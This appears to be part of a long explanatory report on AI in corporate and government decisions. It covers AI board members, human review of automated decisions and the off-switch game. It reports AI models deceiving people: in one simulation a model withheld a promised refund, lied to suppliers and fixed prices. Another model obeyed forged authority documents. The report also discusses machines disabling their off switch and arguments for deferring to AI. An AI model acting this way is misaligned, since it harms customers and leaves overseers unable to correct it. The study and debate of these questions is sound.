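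SKAI's future may depend on a wider reform. On 1 December 2026 the fund got a new chief executive, and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, gave the government a month to prepare changes. He criticised ineffective boards and called the boards of companies the fund owns a "sinecure" (paid posts with little work), according to Zakon.kz's *Изначальные цели создания "Самрук-Қазына" не были достигнуты* (2026). He wants the fund to lead the country in using AI, but warned that AI must not become a toy.

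### A vote that always agrees

SKAI's first six meetings would have included between 18 and 42 items. A program that always printed "for" would have almost the same voting record, and so would an excellent director whose colleagues brought only sound proposals to the board. The record therefore gives no evidence that SKAI has judgement, though it does not show a lack of it either, because human boards usually settle their disagreements before a vote and SKAI's colleagues agreed with each other just as often. SKAI might also have learned what the board tends to approve from its past decisions.

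The fund could learn more by testing SKAI on old proposals, some of which later failed, without telling it the outcomes. It could also record SKAI's opinions before the other directors spoke, publish them where possible, and count how often they led the board to change a plan. A good test would be whether SKAI notices the kind of conflict of interest that Tokayev described, as an independent director should. He said that 57% of the fund's purchases without competitive bidding were deals between its own companies, and that the fund wrote the purchasing rules, did the buying and checked its own compliance.

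SKAI's agreement with the other directors has also made the legal problem less urgent. The board decides by simple majority, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, so discounting a vote that matched everyone else's would not change the result. If the seven human directors had split four to three and SKAI had voted with the three, the vote would have been tied, and someone would have had to establish whether SKAI's vote counted.

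International Holding Company, a large investment company in Abu Dhabi, avoided this difficulty with Aiden Insight, an AI system that attends board meetings as a non-voting observer. *AI & Boards* (Dunshee, 2024) quotes the company's description of Aiden's tasks, which include analysing data, assessing risks, supporting strategic planning and monitoring ethics and compliance. Aiden could still have more influence than SKAI, because an observer that changes several directors' minds affects a decision more than a member that always votes with the majority.

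### AI systems that ran a shop

Running a business tests judgement more directly than voting with a board, because the results show up in the accounts. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in business roles, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They called the experiment Project Vend and the AI Claudius. It chose the stock, set prices, dealt with suppliers and answered customers, while people did the physical work.

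Claudius began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. It ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let customers talk it into discounts. It also told people to send payments to an account that did not exist, and at one point claimed that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Later in 2025 Anthropic tried again with newer models, better software and a second AI, called Seymour Cash, as chief executive. The shop now mostly made money. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The chief executive helped less, since it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Claudius also nearly agreed to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price before someone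 pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958.

The *Wall Street Journal* tested a version in its newsroom, where reporters persuaded Claudius to give away its stock, including a PlayStation. When Seymour Cash tried to stop this, a reporter produced forged documents in which the board suspended its authority, and both AIs accepted them. The business ended up more than $1,000 in the red. These systems could not reliably tell who was entitled to give orders, which anyone who runs a company has to know.

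A simulation from February 2026 produced a different kind of failure. Andon Labs gave AI models $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine business, and told them to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous best model. But it also deliberately withheld a refund it had promised a customer, lied to suppliers, and agreed prices with competing AI models. It may have behaved this way partly because it seemed to realise that the business was not real.

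AI has improved a good deal since these tests, so the early blunders are weak evidence of whether a system in late 2026 could run a shop. The misconduct in the simulation is more worrying because it helped the model do what it had been told to do. Delaware law does not let human directors pursue profit in this way, because a director who knowingly has the company break the law breaches the duty of loyalty even if the company gains.

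### Who pays for an AI director's mistake

Suppose the furniture maker's AI director arranges to fix prices with a competitor. Customers could still sue the company. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If the customers won, the furniture maker's shareholders would bear the cost. They could try to recover the money from a human director, but an AI director has no money to recover.

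Human directors are already protected from paying for many honest mistakes, which limits what shareholders would lose if an AI replaced them. Since 1986 Delaware has let companies shield directors from damages for breaches of the duty of care, and insurance covers many other claims. But companies cannot give directors the same protection for disloyalty. With an AI director, the disloyal person might be a manager who told it to favour plans that increased his bonus. A law allowing AI directors would therefore need to impose duties on whoever selects the system, writes its instructions and can switch it off.

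The law could also make the supplier pay. Resnick compares AI directors to auditors, whom Congress made more accountable after the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. A supplier might accept liability for faulty software, but would be much less willing to guarantee thousands of business decisions. If it had to, it would probably make its AI very cautious, but shareholders usually want directors who will take some risks.

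Responsibility would be harder to assign if the AI cast the deciding vote. If three human directors vote to close the older factory, three vote against, and the AI's vote closes it, the three who opposed the closure should not have to answer for it, and the three who supported it can point out that they could not have closed it alone. If the AI had only advised the board, closing the factory would have required a majority of the human directors, though some might have voted for it only because the AI recommended it.

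## What human approval of machine decisions achieves

The most common safeguard against bad machine decisions is to have a person approve them, as when a board votes on an AI's recommendation. Supporters hope that this person will both catch the machine's mistakes and answer for the result, but a reviewer can do either without the other.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and checks overall results. Most existing policies concern the first kind. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws and policy documents worldwide. Twenty restricted decisions made by a machine alone, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion,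 and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green concluded that people mostly could not do the oversight these policies assigned to them. His evidence predates today's AI, but the job of overseeing a machine's decisions has not changed much.

### What a reviewer needs

A benefits office might use an AI to decide claims and employ a reviewer to approve the AI's decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has published two guides on how to make this kind of review useful.

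The reviewer needs to see more than the machine's decision. If her screen shows only "refuse", she can only approve it or guess. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends giving reasons in plain language and a figure for how confident the system is. She also needs the claimant's own documents, because an explanation of how the AI used a file will not show what was missing from it. Explanations can also do harm. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with a program's help. When the program was wrong but gave a simple, readable explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately.

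The reviewer needs enough time to check each claim. At ten minutes each, 10,000 claims would take one person about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work. An office that bought the AI to save on staff will be tempted to allow much less. The checklist suggests a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during reviews.

A reviewer has to be competent enough to decide the claim herself. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that organisations automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine. A reviewer who only approves decisions may lose the skill of making them. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends having staff decide some cases without the system, and planting errors to see whether they notice.

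A human reviewer needs the authority to refuse the machine's decisions. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but EDPS reports that they had too much work and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared questions from their superiors. A reviewer who keeps seeing the same mistake should also be able to stop the whole system. This requires a machine that lets people stop it, and researchers study whether a machine would do so with a mathematical model called the off-switch game.

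Finally, she must be able to refuse without being worse off for it. If she overrides the AI and turns out to be wrong, the mistake is hers, whereas she can defend a wrong approval by saying that she followed the system. Some agencies add to this imbalance by requiring a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. An office could reduce it by sometimes asking her to give reasons for agreeing with the AI too.

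### How people use a machine's advice

Even people with expertise and authority often follow bad advice from a machine, a tendency called automation bias. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that they were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20–45% of the time when it was wrong, with more experienced radiologists doing better.

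American judges have full authority to reject a program's advice, but they have tended to make the opposite mistake, and some have added errors and bias of their own. Green cites evidence from several places that judges frequently overrode a program's recommendation to release defendants before trial, and that many were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Walter (2023) describes a study in which following the program's advice would have jailed considerably fewer people without making the public less safe.

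In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested whether reviewers correct a machine's discrimination. They recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan and could earn more by choosing well. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game that tested whether they would repay money.

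Some of the professionals decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers warned the group using the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but that group followed its advice in about 55% of cases, as often as the other group followed the fair AI. Random choices would have matched either AI's advice about half the time, so the professionals were hardly obeying it, but their disagreements with the generic AI did not remove its bias. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, since Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians to prefer Italians. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

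Reviews of many experiments suggest that a person and an AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 420 papers on people working with generative AI, such as chatbots. People with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, or about eight points on a test with a standard deviation of 15. But where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations, or about five points, worse than the better of the two. The same team found a similar pattern in a 2024 review of mostly older kinds of AI, where working together helped when the person was better than the AI and did harm when the AI was better.

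These averages cover very different tasks, few of which resemble approving a benefits claim. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's performance alone. AI agents did most of the reviewing, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked just 30 papers at each stage themselves. Because peer review takes time, most of the experiments must have used models weaker than those of late 2026. If AI has since overtaken people at more of these tasks, combining people and AI may now do more harm than the averages suggest.

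Better design can improve how people and AI work together. Combinations of the two did better when they handled different parts of a task, though the experiments do not establish that this was the cause. Making a reviewer record her own decision before she sees the AI's reduces over-reliance, but people like and trust such systems less, according to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), and the office loses most of the time it hoped to save.

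### When a reviewer adds errors

Suppose the benefits office's AI decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 wrong. The reviewer corrects half of these, which removes 250 errors. She also wrongly overturns 5% of the 9,500 right decisions, which adds 475. The office ends up with 725 errors, compared with 500 if nobody had reviewed the decisions.

This happens because there are 19 times as many right decisions for her to spoil as wrong ones for her to fix. If e is the share of decisions the AI gets wrong, c the share of those that she corrects and s the share of right decisions that she spoils, she reduces errors only if

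c × e > s × (1 − e)

With the other figures unchanged, she would have to wrongly change fewer than about 2.6% of the right decisions to reduce the total number of errors. This becomes harder as the AI improves. If the AI made only 100 errors, the same reviewer would correct 50 and add 495, leaving 545.

The reviewer could do better by reviewing fewer decisions. Suppose the AI refuses 1,000 of the claims, and 300 of its 500 errors are among these refusals. If she reviews only the refusals, she corrects 150 errors and wrongly overturns 35 of the 700 correct refusals, which leaves 385 errors in total. She would also focus on the mistakes that matter most to claimants. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit may lose their home, whereas a mistaken payment costs the state money. Counting all errors equally ignores this difference, and how much weight to give it is a value judgement.

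Counting errors also leaves out accountability. An office might reasonably accept some extra errors if every claimant could speak to a person who could explain the decision and change it. But a reviewer can offer this only if she has the time and authority, and otherwise her approval mainly gives her superiors someone to blame.

Green describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers who had used it, although the chief was responsible for the decision to use the system, which by his own account was wrong 96% of the time. Green proposes that before agencies use a system, they justify it publicly, with evidence that its reviewers can do what the agency expects of them, and obtain democratic approval. The people who choose the system would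 then have to answer for it, which is necessary for elected officials to control it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple rule, without any AI, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. From 2015 the government compared the income people had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency, with tax records. Benefits depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for the year. If the recipient did not supply more detail, the system spread the total evenly across the year's fortnights.

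If a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, the system would spread her income evenly over 26 fortnights. This put A$1,000 in each, including those in which she earned nothing. The system would then treat her as having worked while claiming benefits and calculate a debt. The arithmetic was correct, but officials had chosen a method that could not establish what she had earned in any fortnight.

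The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this use of averages did not fit the law. It also found that the 2015 proposal to cabinet left out this warning. Under Robodebt, officials also required recipients to find evidence of what they had earned, sometimes years earlier. Previously, staff had investigated mismatches themselves, for example by contacting employers.

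Recipients could object, but this did little to stop the scheme. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed its method, and most recipients never heard of his decisions because the tribunal did not publish them. The government did not concede that such a debt was unlawful until November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by a recipient. By then it had pursued 433,000 people for A$1.7 billion, according to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister. They add that mothers testified their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

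Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but EDPS reports that many passed them without proper review because managers wanted a high volume processed. More careful checking would have caught some false debts, but a reviewer who applied the official method correctly would have reached the same wrong figure as the computer. To correct it, she would have needed the authority to reject the method, and Centrelink's staff did not have that authority. One of them, Colleen Taylor, warned the head of her department about false debts in 2017, but the scheme continued for more than two years afterwards.

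### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal did involve a system that learned from data. The tax authority used it to give parents' applications for childcare allowance a risk score, and sent those with the highest scores to officials for checking. Not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score, which the country's data protection authority later found discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials did not know why the system had given an application a high score, which they needed to know to review it properly.

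Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that this system wrongly accused about 35,000 families of fraud. The parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal put much more of the blame on people in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). Officials had stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childcare agency. They also interpreted the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove that she had paid a few hundred euros of her own share might have to repay the full amount. If officials decided that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, she could not repay in affordable instalments.

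Parents could object and go to court, but the authority was slow to answer objections and often withheld relevant documents. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019. The committee criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned in January 2021.

Replacing the authority's risk scores with random checks would have removed one source of discrimination. But parents would still have had to repay whole allowances over small gaps in their paperwork, because people had made that rule and others had upheld it.

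### What European law requires

Since 25 May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene, put their case and contest the result.

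A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a person signs it. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, treats a decision as solely automated unless a human intervenes in a meaningful way. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But Article 22 would have done little for most of the Dutch parents, because officials had made the decisions that ruined them.

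The AI Act classes many systems for benefits, hiring and credit as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, notice when they malfunction, override their results and stop them. The article generally lets a person monitor a system without approving each decision, though two people must confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The act mentions automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier observe in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the act divides responsibility for it unequally between developers and the organisations that use their systems.

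These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that both laws say too little about the quality of oversight. Neither article expressly requires an organisation to prove that its reviewers reduce errors, so the benefits office could perhaps comply with both even if its reviewer increased errors from 500 to 725. The EDPS checklist recommends measuring how many errors reviewers detect and how often they override the system. An office would also need to check how many of those overrides were right.

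### The UAE's plan

The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI for so many government decisions that people could not properly review every one. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors and services would move within two years to agentic AI, systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. He said this would be for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the state news agency WAM's report *Mohammed bin Rashid reveals new UAE government framework to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). He also said the government would judge ministers partly on how fast they adopted it.

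In May the cabinet approved a first list of services to move and a programme to train 80,000 employees. By August the plan also covered strategy and policy work, and officials described its core principle as "human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). In September the government unveiled 32 AI assistants that analyse proposed policies and laws and make recommendations to ministers.

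The UAE cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) describes its target as "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of government operations, services and procedures. That could include an official using AI to draft a letter, which is far from autonomous decision-making. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of Reem Finance, says in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the 50% target is achievable if services that AI assists count towards it. He thinks problems of trust and accountability still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

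The strategy also aims to halve the time government operations take and to improve the quality and accuracy of their results by 90%. If this means 90% fewer errors, the AI in the benefits office would make 50 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and its reviewer's changes would raise the total to about 520. A government that achieved such accuracy would have good reason to stop reviewing routine approvals, less reason to stop reviewing refusals, and no reason to make appeals harder.

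Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan reckless. They argue that an AI agent can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, that nobody may be able to reconstruct a long chain of automated steps, and that citizens will have to prove their innocence to a machine. Their main examples, Robodebt and the Dutch scandal, are better evidence for this burden on citizens than for the unreliability of AI. Their point about incentives is stronger. Judging ministers by the speed of adoption could pressure them in the way volume targets pressured Centrelink's staff, and a minister who kept a slow but useful review might look like a failure.

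"Human leads" could mean that an official approves each decision, or only that ministers set the goals. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC suggests in Computer Weekly that governments settle in advance which decisions a machine may make alone, which need human review and which people must make. Renewing a driving licence might belong in the first group, but refusing to renew someone's residency probably should not. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh imagine a migrant worker who loses his right to stay because the system cannot read his employer's paperwork. He cannot vote in the UAE, where even citizens do not elect the ministers, so he would have to find an official with the authority to reverse the decision before he had to leave.

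## Handing decisions to a superintelligence built to serve people

The migrant worker needs an official who can overrule the machine because the machine might be wrong about him. Some people think a superintelligence could eventually be wrong so rarely that such officials would do more harm than good. They mean a system whose actual goal is to give people what they want. Nobody knows how to build one yet, but if somebody did, many objections to present-day systems would not apply to it.

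### The case for handing over

A superintelligence could read every medical trial, every hospital's accounts and every patient's complaint, which no health minister can do, and work out how they bear on one another. According to the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded more generally in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that people should defer to a superintelligence whenever they feasibly can, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than theirs.

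That principle covers beliefs but not value judgements, and people make moral mistakes too. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) notes that people who were not very old then could remember when black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus, and he wonders which of today's ordinary practices our descendants will find as bad. A mind that could find such mistakes early might spare their victims decades of waiting for change.

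A superintelligence would also have no career to protect, no relatives to favour and no use for a bribe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) warns against letting AI displace people from government, but accepts that a state run largely by AI could have less crime, less petty corruption, higher revenue and more efficient services.

A superintelligence could also pay attention to everyone. If an official spent ten minutes with each of a city's 100,000 residents, the conversations would take about ten years, and by the end the first residents would have changed their minds. Many copies of a superintelligence could hold all the conversations in a day, at greater length, and forget nothing. They would listen to three families whose children share a rare disease as carefully as to a large employer.

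Refusing a handover can also harm people. If the region's machine would save four more lives a year than its health board, then four more people die each year that the board keeps making the decisions. Supporters of handover can fairly ask their opponents to compare the machine with the governments people actually have, including those that ran Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits system.

### Wants that people do not have yet

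Such a system would still need an aim. People could try to write down everything they value, but they would leave things out and get others wrong. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's ideas, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who would have told a superintelligence to bring about glorious deaths in battle. Some of our own values may look just as strange in two thousand years.

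Bostrom discussed a way around this called indirect normativity. Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Indirect normativity*, defines it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) lists it with three other ways of giving an AI good motives, which Bostrom called direct specification (writing the goals down), domestication (keeping the goals modest) and augmentation (starting with a mind that already has decent motives and making it more intelligent).

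People who disagree about an answer can sometimes agree on a method for finding it. Arbital uses the analogy of two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure, but both might accept one that worked out the mass from the evidence.

The best-known method is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed ten years before Bostrom's book. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not help him. Yudkowsky similarly wanted a superintelligence to work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be, and had matured together for longer. It would then act on the wishes they shared. Nearly everyone would presumably want humanity to survive. They would probably never agree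 about pizza toppings, so Arbital recommends that the system leave those alone.

These predictions would often be shaky, and Yudkowsky suggested three measures of how shaky:

- Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wants are.
- Muddle is how far they contradict each other.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as she is now.

A villager is a short distance from her extrapolated self if she would accept the closure of her clinic as soon as she saw the ambulance times. The distance is medium if she would need years of education first, and long if she could never understand the reason. Yudkowsky thought that as this distance grows, the case for doing something to people should weaken much faster than the case for stopping something. He also thought that if the extrapolation became too chaotic, the system should call a programmer or shut itself down safely.

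He did not intend this as a permanent government. The system's main job would be to find out what people wanted to replace it with, which might be a constitution, another AI or nothing. He expected direct voting to take over once people's decisions matched their considered wants. Arbital says that the scheme is far too difficult for anyone's first superintelligence, and that developers should begin with a system limited to particular tasks.

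### Results that depend on the method

Even if the machine made no mistakes, the wants it extrapolated might depend on how someone had set up the extrapolation. Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable starting definitions could lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. He hoped that any of them would lead to a world that was nice to live in. The villager might reasonably want to know who picked the starting definition.

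Somebody would also have to decide whose wants to extrapolate. The Arbital article recommends including everyone now alive, partly because people could agree on such a simple rule. A commenter on the article replies that others could argue just as well for including all creatures, everyone who has ever lived or future generations, or for giving more weight to people who already have more influence.

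Small details of the procedure could matter enormously. One way to combine people's conflicting wants is through bargaining, like that between parties in a parliament, so that a minority that cared intensely about animal suffering could win on that issue. In one version, if the bargaining fails, a participant chosen at random decides everything. In 2023 Yudkowsky accepted an objection to this version from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If the best future is worth +1 to the other 99%, failed bargaining is worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, to them. The 99% would be better off accepting a future worth nothing to them, so the 1% could demand almost everything. Yudkowsky commented that anyone who might miss this problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably clever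 enough to carry out his proposal.

Another worry is that most people might still be selfish after extrapolation. Arbital describes a case in which 90% of humanity would choose a world where they could own and hurt artificial minds. It suggests letting the extrapolated wants of the project's contributors approve or reject the result. This might prevent such an outcome, but it would give the people who built and paid for the machine a veto over everyone else's future.

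### The off-switch game

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a different approach, a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, which gives it a reason to keep consulting people. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Inferring preferences from behaviour requires some assumptions about people's mistakes, but the machine can start work before it has a complete answer.

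*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, shows how this could work. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In the game, a machine that is trying to do what is best for a person considers an action that might help or harm her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and let her either allow the action or switch the machine off.

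Suppose the region's machine is considering whether to replace the two local hospitals with a central one. It thinks that the change is worth +10 to the residents with a probability of 0.6 and −10 with a probability of 0.4. Its choices have these expected values:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Letting a perfect human judge decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

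The judge adds 4 because she would stop the plan if it were bad. A machine that cares about the residents therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working. If she decided at random, it would have no such reason, because it would learn nothing from her decision.

Real judges make mistakes. If she decides wrongly at a rate e, whether the plan is good or bad, asking her is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

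This beats acting at once only while e is below 0.4. When the machine is more confident, she has to be more reliable:

| Machine's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a perfect judge | Asking beats acting while her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

When a mistake in either direction would be equally bad, the machine should ask a person only if she is wrong less often than it expects to be. If it is 99% confident, she must make fewer than one mistake in 100 decisions. It should therefore not ask the benefits office's reviewer, who wrongly overturned 5% of correct decisions.

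A constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people are more likely to make mistakes when little is at stake, but they reach a similar result. A machine that is certain what someone wants will defer to her only if she is perfectly rational. For example, they say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls their assumptions about beliefs and mistakes typically unrealistic. It extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs or mistakes and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

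By this argument, human judgement is needed only while the machine is unsure what people want and people are reliable enough to help. A superintelligence that had studied people for years might seldom be unsure, and citizens would then be in the toddler's position. Designers could make it less confident than the evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many options.

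Some mistakes are far worse than the matching successes are good, which would keep people involved for longer. If a good outcome were worth 10 and a bad one −1,000 instead of −10, acting at 99% confidence would have an expected value of −0.1. Asking a person would then be the best choice even if she were wrong almost half the time.

The 99% figure is also the machine's own estimate. Suppose it is right only 80% of the time when it reports 99% confidence. A judge who erred in 10% of cases would improve its decisions, but the machine would ignore her. Someone has to compare its confidence with its results, which may take decades to arrive for decisions such as where to build a hospital. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that their game gives the machine no other source of information about what the person wants. If it had one, such as accurate digital twins of the residents, it might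 disable the switch, consult that source and then decide.

### Wanting to decide

In the game, a person's decision matters only as a way of catching mistakes. But many people want to govern themselves even if they would do it less well than a machine. Supporters of a handover can reasonably reply that a system built to serve human wants would respect that wish too. If deciding for themselves is worth an extra 1 to the residents, a machine that is 99% confident should ask them as long as they err less than 11% of the time. Without that extra value, the limit would be 1%. Yudkowsky similarly guessed that people's extrapolated wants would favour a few background rules that anyone could learn, and leave individuals to run their own lives.

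This addresses the fear that a machine would manage everybody for their own good. But it makes self-government one want among many, and other wants can outweigh it. If the stakes were ten times higher and deciding were still worth 1, the residents would keep the decision only if they erred less than 2% of the time. They would keep control of minor matters and lose it over major ones, the reverse of what most democrats hope for. People may well care more about deciding important questions, which would raise the limit again, but the machine would estimate how much more they care.

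A person's extrapolated self might also be happy to give up a vote that she now wants to keep. Yudkowsky says that when people help each other, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should settle the matter, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's real wishes while Fred protests, because people predict each other badly and enjoy meddling. A superintelligence might have neither fault, so he allows its extrapolation to override a present decision that someone would later look back on in horror. A villager who thinks she has a right to decide would still want the superintelligence to wait until she changes her mind, even if it has good grounds to predict that she will.

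The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that someone with a kindly master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Citizens would be in a similar position if a machine let them vote only because it had calculated that voting pleased them. A power to overrule the machine would change that, but only if the machine could not take that power away.

### Ants and their humans

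The off-switch game also assumes that the person understands the plan she is judging. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer asks what would happen if she could not understand it. He imagines that ants had somehow made humans serve them, by the ants' own standards, and writes seven short memoirs in the voices of these humans.

In the first scenario, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters but never develop science, so they don't know what to do when a disease kills the ants. In another, they enjoy killing anteaters so much that they farm the animals and release them beside the ants' nests. Restrictions that might prevent this also make the humans less helpful. Some are free to study but must keep to their old tasks, so they identify the fungus that is killing the colonies and do nothing about it. Others may only give advice, and they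 cannot explain infection to an ant. A third group may act only in ways an ant would recognise, so they can lead infected ants away from the nest but cannot use a fungicide.

The humans have more freedom in the last two memoirs. In one, they may do anything except alter the ants' way of life, and they fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, who have no concept of a planet. In the other, they try to serve the ants' extrapolated wants. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides, after some controversy, that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light.

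Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand such a journey would have to be a different creature. The council could stop guessing and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be following its own view of what is good for ants. Yudkowsky's long-distance extrapolations face the same difficulty. He says he would want a reason he could understand before turning the world over to an incomprehensible volition.

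Unlike ants, people can ask questions and learn. Conitzer says people might, with enough help, understand everything that matters, but he is not confident of it, and he notes that people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of work on it. He also suspects that many researchers have a less extreme kind of AI in mind. However clever the machine becomes, people will still understand what it means to close a clinic. His analogy applies better to options that nobody has yet imagined. A person's approval of those might be no better than a coin toss, in which case even a machine that was only 60% sure would do better to act at once than to ask her. A region could forbid every plan that its residents cannot understand, but it might then go without its equivalent of the fungicide.

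Conitzer thinks leaving decisions to a superintelligence would be less worrying if there are moral facts, because it would be more likely than people to discover them. But people might not like what it found. He asks whether they would accept it if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with lizards.

### Losing influence without a takeover

A country could also lose control to machines without voting to hand it over, and without any machine trying to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people fairly well partly because they need them. Voters and consumers have open influence, but a state also depends, less visibly, on its citizens for taxes, work and military service. This has given rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens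 less and can more easily ignore them.

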